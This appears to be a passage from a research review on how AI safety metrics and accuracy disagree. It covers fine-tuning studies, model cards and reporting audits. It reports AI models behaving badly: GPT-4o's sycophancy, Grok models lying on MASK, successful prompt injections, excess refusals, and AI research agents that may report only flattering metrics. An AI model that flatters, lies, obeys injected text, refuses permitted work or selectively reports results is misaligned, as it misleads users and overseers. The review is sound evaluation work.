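Two methods applied to the same starting model can produce models with different levels of ability. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study from the National Research Council of Canada. They compared LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the added weights after training, towards the direction in which the developer's post-training had moved the model.

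Each method produced 20 checkpoints per model and task, from four settings and five passes through the data. For LoRA, the researchers chose the most accurate checkpoint. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the safest and the most accurate. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts:

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
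| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B, school maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Qwen-8B, school maths | 76.8%, 7.0% | 71.0%, 5.1% | 81.6%, 5.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

At its safest checkpoint, SafeLoRA lowers Llama-8B's maths accuracy by 19 points, and the safety and accuracy metrics rank SafeLoRA and LoRA in opposite orders. If the most accurate checkpoint is used instead, SafeLoRA more than halves the harmful responses with no detectable loss of accuracy. For Qwen-8B on maths, switching from the safest to the most accurate checkpoint turns an accuracy loss into a gain. On science, SafeLoRA is no more accurate than LoRA and gives more harmful responses, whichever checkpoint is used.

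Comparing each method's most accurate checkpoint is closer to what a developer would do, but the methods' accuracies can still differ. A stricter comparison would plot accuracy against harm for all 20 checkpoints of each method and check whether one method is safer at every level of accuracy. Picking the safest of 20 checkpoints also favours lucky results, unless the researchers then test that checkpoint on new prompts.

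### Scores that vary between runs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), an earlier study from the same institute, measured how much luck affects a safety score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless collections of instructions, repeated each run five times with different random seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

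In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs with the same model, data and settings, which implies a standard deviation of about four points. If two methods both varied that much and researchers ran each only once, a gap of less than about 11 points would be within two standard errors. Most cases varied less. Still, the 5.5-point improvement from Latif and colleagues' safety repair came from a single training run, so it needs repeating.

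Fraser and colleagues got different results even when they tested the same finished model repeatedly, because its words were chosen partly at random. Asked to insult a group of foreign students, one model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another. Increasing this randomness raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a single Llama run might have shown the opposite.

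Despite this variation, the main finding that fine-tuning made the models more harmful held in every combination of model and data, so noisy scores can still be enough to establish a large effect. The effect of longer training is less clear. In this study, harmfulness rose or stayed level with more passes through the data, but in a later study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it usually rose at first and then fell.

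Having too few models can also produce a false trade-off. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several safety tests for models that act as agents. R-Judge asks a model to judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, while AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks to carry out as an agent. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

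### Scores that measure something else

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 53% of the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than a program that labels every record unsafe, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A training method could therefore raise a model's score just by making it label more records unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe records judged correctly and the share of unsafe records judged correctly, gives that program only 0.5.

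AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have been worse at carrying out the tasks. If a training method made such a model more competent, its safety score could fall even if it attempted harmful tasks no more often than before.

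Incompetence can also make a model look dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and the share of its responses rated harmful rose from 27% to 49%. Many of its replies to unsafe requests were a single letter, because that was the format it had learned. Llama Guard, the model that graded the replies, labelled many of these letters unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise researchers to measure the fluency of replies as well as their safety.

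The grader and the benchmark also affected results for fluent replies. As the smallest Llama model was trained longer on general instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its replies as harmful, but another grader judged that it complied with more of the unsafe requests. Both can be true because a model can respond to an unsafe request with harmless advice. A researcher using only one grader would see only one of these trends. After training on maths, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

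In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of problem across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models similarly. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but among those labelled as measuring refusal or bias, correlations were often near or below zero. The tests of faithful reasoning discussed earlier disagree with each other in a similar way. A benchmark's scoring method was about twice as good as the property it was supposed to measure at predicting which other benchmarks it resembled.

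BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions such as who is strong, when the text says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, so a training method that improved reasoning could appear to reduce bias.

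Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may cover several separate properties. They also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. This disagreement is consistent with the tests' design, since tests of excessive refusal are meant to detect that problem.

### A checklist for opposite rankings

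Before concluding that two metrics rank training methods in opposite orders, a researcher can work through these checks:

1. Confirm that both methods started from the same model, with the same data and computing budget where possible.
2. Train each method several times with different seeds, and check that both gaps exceed the variation between runs as well as the sampling error.
3. Work out how the second metric would change if only accuracy changed. If it would change in the observed direction, use a metric that doesn't depend on accuracy or compare checkpoints with similar accuracy.
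4. Compare the methods across many checkpoints, and choose the ones to report using different data from the final test.
5. Calculate the score of a trivial policy, such as refusing everything, always answering "unsafe" or always claiming 100% confidence.
6. Read a sample of the responses, especially where a score changed sharply, to rule out gibberish, formatting faults and failed attempts.
7. Repeat the safety measurement with a second benchmark and a second grader, and report any disagreement between them.

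Shi and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable maths problems passes several of these checks. Refusals of unanswerable problems rose far more than differences between seeds are likely to explain, and the model wasn't refusing everything, because it would then have failed the ordinary maths tests. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K is less certain, because only repeated training runs could show whether it exceeds the variation between seeds.

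## Released models: what laboratories did when the metrics disagreed

Laboratories rarely have clean comparisons of training methods when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then merges the promising ones into a single model before deciding whether to launch it. A release therefore shows how a company weighs conflicting metrics, but it is weak evidence about any one training method. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Most are public because the laboratory published the worse figure, and one because the company explained a failure that users had already seen. If a laboratory noticed a conflict and did not publish the figure, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

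### GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. It generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets covering maths, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, where a small number of users try the new model and OpenAI looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI published no figures for either.

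The new model was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the training changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so even a careful experiment on one change may not predict the effect of combining several.

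OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with each new model before launch, in what it called "vibe checks". Some staff said the behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a few people's impressions. It relied on the scores, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

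Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The company withdrew a model that users in its A/B tests had liked.

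It also announced changes to how it approves launches:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a launch. Previously OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress.
- OpenAI will block a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
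- Some models will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

Only the second rule could have changed the decision in April. But OpenAI didn't say how strong the testers' doubts must be, and a company that often updates a model will probably hear some doubts about every version.

### o3

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 the same month. Its predecessor, o1, had scored lower on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports two metrics for this test, accuracy and hallucination rate:

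| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 was 12 points more accurate than o1, but its hallucination rate was twice as high. (o4-mini did worse than o1 on both, so those two metrics agree about it.)

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 answered about 63% of them and o3 about 92%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, of which 12 more were right and 17 more were wrong. A larger share of o3's answers were also wrong, 36% compared with 25%. The extra questions may have been harder, in which case o3 could have been just as reliable as o1 on the questions o1 answered.

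Willison (2025), a software developer who copied the table to his blog, couldn't find any further details of PersonQA and wasn't sure the rise deserved the headlines it might get. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the sampling error without knowing the number of questions. But both gaps would exceed two standard errors if the test had at least about 140 questions, which seems likely.

OpenAI had both figures and released o3 anyway. Its account of the GPT-4o episode, published in early May, helps explain the decision by showing that a poor result on a hallucination test did not normally stop a launch at the time.

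### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on the science questions of GPQA rose from 60.1% to 82.8%, and on the 2025 AIME from 27.5% to 72.0%, although the older model answered without reasoning first. Google also ran automated tests of safety and instruction following. The table gives the change from Gemini 2.0 Flash in percentage points, first for the April 2025 preview and then for the version that Google made generally available:

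| Automated test | Preview | General release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy violations, text (lower is better) | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Policy violations, prompts with images (lower is better) | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Policy violations, several languages (lower is better) | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| Instruction following (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 |

The new model followed instructions much better and broke Google's content policies more often. Both changes grew between the preview and the general release.

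Google knew this from its development tests. Its staff read the flagged responses and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The real violations mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. A separate team tested the model on prompts that the developers had not seen and found content safety similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and approved the release.

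Google's explanation is plausible. The company had trained the model to stop refusing harmless prompts, and a model that accepts more borderline requests will sometimes comply when it should refuse. But Google doesn't report what share of the flagged responses were false positives. False positives could explain the increase only if the automated grader made more of them on the new model than on the old one. The model card also omits the violation rates themselves, and a rise of 8.7 points from 1% would be much more worrying than the same rise from 30%.

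Later models in the series reversed the direction. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports 3.1 points fewer text violations than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further drop of 3.9 points, both with few unjustified refusals. Google has revised its tests between model cards before and has warned that results from different cards are not directly comparable, so the two drops can't reliably be added to show that it has undone most of the earlier regression.

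### Grok 4.1

xAI's release of Grok 4.1 in November 2025 resembles the GPT-4o case, except that xAI had measured the problem. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other reasoning models as the reward model. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model beat the previous version 64.78% of the time. It also ranked first on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous responses, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

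xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports worse results on both of its behavioural tests. On MASK, the benchmark that separates lies from mistakes, Grok 4 lied on 43% of questions. Grok 4.1 lied on 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. On a test where the user suggests a wrong answer, the rate of sycophantic replies rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without.

xAI used 1,000 MASK questions, so the six-point rise is between two and three standard errors, while the three-point rise could easily be chance. The card doesn't give the number of questions for the sycophancy test, but a rate that nearly triples is unlikely to be noise unless the test was very small.

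In the card, xAI writes that training for honesty reduced how often Grok 4.1 lied, and that similar training reduced sycophancy. But Grok 4.1 did worse on both tests than Grok 4, the only earlier model in the table. xAI's statements could both be true if it is comparing Grok 4.1 with a version that lacked this training, though it reports no results for such a version.

xAI began serving preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users on 1 November. It released the model to everyone on 17 November, the date on the model card.

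*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reports that xAI's risk framework set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK, so Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. The limit may not have mattered much, since a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate was 71.9%. The company argued that this wasn't a serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

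### Grok 4.20

The next case, from April 2026, went the other way on honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over Grok 4 in honesty and calibration, and some capabilities improved too, such as interpreting figures from biology papers (29% to 66%). These are the main behavioural results for the version that works as a single agent, with Grok 4.1's figures where xAI published them:

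| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies on MASK | 43% | 49% | 27% |
| Answers changed to suit the user | 7% | 19% | 4% |
| Calibration error, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.58 | – | 0.19 |
| Cooperation with misuse that the system prompt encourages | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Harmful tasks carried out, AgentHarm | – | 14% | 30% |
| Successful prompt injections, AgentDojo | – | 5% | 33% |

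Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard expert-level questions. Accuracy alone would explain the whole improvement in calibration only if it had risen by almost 40 points. The comparison on MASK is less certain. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK but may have reused Grok 4's result from the original version, since the 43% it reports for Grok 4 matches the earlier card.

The model was also twice as likely as Grok 4 to help with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. xAI calls this a side effect of following system prompts better, and suggests that better instruction following may also explain the gain in honesty. That is puzzling, because MASK pressures models to say false things, so a more obedient model might lie more. A simpler explanation is that xAI penalised deception and other harmful tendencies during training.

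The last two rows combine results from separate cards. The Grok 4.20 card does not include Grok 4.1's scores on these tests, so someone who read only that card could not compare the two models. xAI may have changed the test conditions, but if they were similar, prompt injections succeeded more than six times as often against Grok 4.20 as against Grok 4.1.

xAI tested the model throughout training and released it with these results. It judged that, with safeguards such as refusal training and filters on incoming requests, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models. It also said that it would look into further protections for agents, including real-time monitoring.

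### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from the company that now develops Grok, compares a later 2026 model with Grok 4.5. The newer model is better at many tasks, though it lost 3.7 points on a test of searching for information in several steps. The safety results go in both directions:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing security flaws in code (higher is better) | 49.4% | 58.7% |
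| Practical laboratory questions (higher is better) | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Standard jailbreaks that succeed (lower is better) | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongReject jailbreaks that succeed (lower is better) | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Lies on a regraded MASK (lower is better) | 0.67% | 1.90% |

Grok 4.6 appeared to have become more robust on the standard jailbreaks but less robust on StrongReject, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would have missed the disagreement.

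SpaceXAI changed how it grades MASK so that false statements no longer count as lies if the model is obviously playing a role. The dishonesty rates of around 1% for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are therefore not comparable with Grok 4.20's 27%. The rate nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 but remained low. On 1,000 questions, the number xAI used for Grok 4.1, this would be about 7 lies for Grok 4.5 and 19 for Grok 4.6, a difference of a little over two standard errors.

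In biology, SpaceXAI gave up some usefulness for safety. One of its tests consists of questions that are not malicious but whose answers could help someone build a biological weapon. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most serious ones, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5, so it was less willing to help with questions that a legitimate researcher might ask. Without production safeguards, Grok 4.6 was slightly better than Grok 4.5 at troubleshooting virology experiments, with 67.4% accuracy against 65.5%.

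Laboratories often measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, which is the right way to find out what a model could do if misused. But the resulting score doesn't fall when the released model refuses more questions, so only a separate test of refusals shows how much help honest users lose.

The SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini are a clearer example of lower accuracy alongside better safety. Even there, the lower accuracy may have been a by-product of training the model to make fewer errors rather than something OpenAI chose.

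### How accuracy and hallucination rate order current models

Each laboratory chooses the tests in its own model cards, so model cards are a poor basis for comparing companies. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives every model the same 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A second model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

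Unlike accuracy, the hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it fails to get right. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 40 right, so its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. The second gets 70 right, so its rate is 20/30, or 67%. The second model knows more and makes no more errors, yet its rate is twice as high. A training method that teaches a model new facts can therefore raise its hallucination rate without adding any false answers.

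A third metric, the net score, avoids this problem. It is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The table gives results from the launch in November 2025 and from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for version 1.1, as of 1 November 2026. Some entries, including the whole "wrong" column, are calculated from the published figures.

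| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

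In 2025, GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score because it guessed so often. Among current models, Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon gets about nine fewer right than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Three different models therefore rank first on three reasonable metrics. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

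The net score has its own weakness. A model that never answered would score zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Even the most cautious real model, however, attempted 42% of the questions.

The same results feed into the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the weight in the index and the hallucination rate 5%. With those weights, Carbon scores about 10.3 out of 15 points and Fable about 8.4. The index thus rewards caution, but a one-point gain in accuracy raises the score twice as much as a one-point drop in the hallucination rate.

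Some new models improve on both accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in September, had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy was also four points higher. Because the hallucination rate is measured only on questions the model did not answer correctly, and Astra had fewer of those, its total number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%.

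GPT-6 Astra still scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests. It scored 68% on DeepSWE, a coding test, compared with Sol's 72%. It was also about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, which uses the Elo system from chess to rate models on realistic office work. Astra took an average of 24 turns on the office tasks, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped working too soon.

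## Audits: how often the second metric goes unreported

Readers can only see that two metrics disagree if someone publishes both. When a safety-relevant metric seems to be missing from a paper or model card, there are four possible explanations:

- **Never measured.** OpenAI's release tests didn't cover sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.
- **Measured but unpublished.** The developer has the figure and keeps it private.
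- **Discontinued.** The developer published the metric for an earlier model and then stopped.
- **Published where few will look.** The figure is in an appendix or a separate document, while the abstract or launch announcement gives only the better one.

An auditor can detect a metric that was dropped from later reports by comparing old documents with new ones, and can find one reported somewhere easy to miss by reading everything. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing metric was never measured or was measured but not published without interviews or access to internal records.

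### What laboratories publish

For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The second group includes SimpleQA, the bias test BBQ and the jailbreak test StrongREJECT. These are the counts from its two tables:

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
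| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability entries but only 5 of the 63 responsible-AI entries. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with more than two responsible-AI results. Stanford HAI had pointed out the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports.

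Stanford HAI cautions that laboratories test their models internally but rarely disclose the results on a shared set of benchmarks. An empty entry could mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer kept the result private, or that it published a different test. Grok 4.1 has no entries, for example, yet xAI's model card gives results for lying, sycophancy and prompt injection. The tables are better evidence that outsiders can't compare models on safety than that laboratories don't measure it. The nine responsible-AI entries also leave out calibration and faithful reasoning, so a developer could fill in all nine without reporting either.

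Independent testers only partly make up for this. Stanford HAI found that public evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI mostly test reasoning, coding and maths, though AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is an exception.

The same report includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. This is only indirect evidence about safety metrics, because the index also covers matters such as training data, computing resources and what happens after release.

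Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked calibration reporting more directly by reviewing the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families from seven developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. They found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none on calibration. OpenAI had published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, so it stopped reporting the metric. The review doesn't show whether the other six developers ever reported it.

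Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say their review is illustrative, not complete, and may have missed isolated cases. It also didn't include xAI, which reported calibration error for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Laboratories therefore rarely report calibration, but at least one has. A laboratory that doesn't report it may still publish other results about overconfidence. OpenAI, for example, has reported how often its models answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

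### A larger review, with interviews

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It checked them for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. These topics don't include calibration, honesty or robustness, though sensitive content overlaps with appropriate refusal.

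A source scored 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reporting averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reporting averaged 2.64. The 0.77 probably includes what developers published after release, because companies' release reports averaged only 0.56.

The gap between developers and outsiders comes partly from how the researchers collected the sources. They found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a study of bias was bound to score above 0 on bias, whereas a release report scored 0 on every topic it left out. The comparison shows that outsiders explain their evaluations well, but it doesn't show that a typical model gets a thorough outside evaluation on all seven topics.

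The average score for release reports fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Scores for reporting environmental costs fell furthest, from 2.25 to 0.18 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Some quarters include only a few models, and new developers who report little could lower the average even if no developer reported less than before. But Reuel and colleagues also compared each developer with its own past reporting. Meta evaluated bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

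To learn why developers leave results out, the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. Some described metrics that nobody measures. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned too few staff or a lack of meaningful tests. Another said companies keep quiet about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. That is closer to withholding a result, although a company with that worry might also choose not to measure. Sensitive content gets more attention because a model that produces hate speech embarrasses its developer.

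Interviews can show whether a missing result was never measured or was measured but not published, which counting published figures can't. These ten interviews show that developers have reasons both for not measuring and for not publishing, but the sample is far too small to show which is more common. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't represent smaller organisations or most of the world outside Europe and North America.

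### What research papers report

Most comparisons of training methods appear in research papers, not model cards. An older audit by Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, covered papers from leading conferences on language and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of the 200 papers they sampled, 195 evaluated a machine learning model:

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 195) |
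| --- | --- |
| Accuracy or error rate | 76 |
| Results on test data from the same distribution as the training data | 175 |
| Results on test data from a different distribution | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 31 |
| Error bars or another measure of variation | 26 |
| Fairness analysis | 0 |

Of these, testing on a different distribution is the closest to a safety-relevant metric, and 27% of the papers did it. Most of the others gave readers no way to see whether a method that did better on familiar data would do worse on shifted data. Only 13% gave error bars, so even when a paper reported two metrics, readers often couldn't check whether a disagreement exceeded the noise. These papers predate ChatGPT, and current practice may be better or worse.

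Thomas (2026), in *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization*, audited 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 in a narrower field. Bayesian optimisation is a way of searching for the best drug, chemical reaction or software setting when each trial is expensive, and these papers use results from earlier searches to speed up new ones. One family of metrics measures whether the search ever tried the best option, and the other measures how quickly it found good ones. Of the 40 papers, 80% reported only one family.

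A paper that reports only one metric can hide a disagreement about which method is better. With 100 trials per search on drug-response data, an exploratory rule called REIGN tried the best drug in 71.5% of searches. A greedy rule, which always tries whatever currently looks best, did so in 65.2%. But the greedy rule scored better on the other metric because it found good options sooner.

Both families measure capability, so the 20% is not an estimate for safety-relevant metrics. It does suggest that extra work isn't the main reason for leaving out a second metric, since Thomas calculated both families from the same searches. Measuring jailbreak resistance or faithfulness requires separate tests, so authors have another reason to skip those.

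Neither audit covers papers on training methods such as RLHF and RLVR, so neither measures how often those papers omit the second metric. Collecting known reversals can't measure this either, because a reversal can't appear in a paper that reports only one of the two metrics. To estimate the rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of papers on training methods and count how many report a safety-relevant metric alongside accuracy.

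Even that count would not distinguish metrics that authors never measured from those they measured but left out. It also could not identify results that appear only in an appendix unless the auditors recorded where each result appeared.

### Why medicine can measure outcome switching

Medical researchers can often tell whether a result is missing from a published trial. Before a clinical trial starts, its investigators normally enter it in a public registry and list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. An auditor can compare that list with the published paper to see which outcomes were left out or added. Replacing a registered outcome with a new one after seeing the data is called outcome switching. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford made this comparison for trials in leading medical journals and wrote to the journals about the discrepancies it found.

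AI researchers seldom preregister their studies. Someone who trains two models can test them on twenty benchmarks and publish the results from five, leaving no public record of the other fifteen. An auditor then has no full list of tests to compare with the paper.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. A new solver needs to be fast as well as accurate, and physics-informed neural networks are known to be much slower than standard methods at this task. McGreivy and Hakim could therefore assume that researchers who used these networks knew how a speed comparison would turn out.

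In a random sample of 60 such papers, only 7 compared speed with a standard method anywhere in the text, and 5 did so in the abstract. Of 76 papers claiming that other neural solvers were faster or needed less computation than a standard method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. That contrast is somewhat unfair, because McGreivy and Hakim selected the 76 for making a speed comparison. Still, 53 of the 60 papers in the random sample left out a metric that matters to users and on which their method would have looked bad. Some authors may have thought the slowness too well known to mention.

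They also found results published where few readers will look. Three papers compared their method with a weak alternative in the abstract and with a stronger one only in the main text or appendix.

If people who compare training methods behave similarly, the missing safety figures are probably worse on average than the published ones. A reader who relied only on the published results would then underestimate how often accuracy and safety disagree. But this evidence comes from computational physics, and even there McGreivy and Hakim regard their results as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

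### Whether AI research agents pick flattering metrics

AI systems now run some experiments and write the papers themselves, which allows a more direct test. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a task with two equally valid metrics and recorded which metrics the agents used.

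The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Both metrics were versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. The researchers then flipped the labels of 30% of the test sequences that had the most shapes, or of those that had the most colours. This lowered one metric more than the other, so an agent that wanted to look good could report only the higher one. They ran each combination ten times:

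| Agent | Metric listed first in the instructions | Flattering metric | Shape metric only | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 2 | 5 | 3 |
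| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 7 | 3 |

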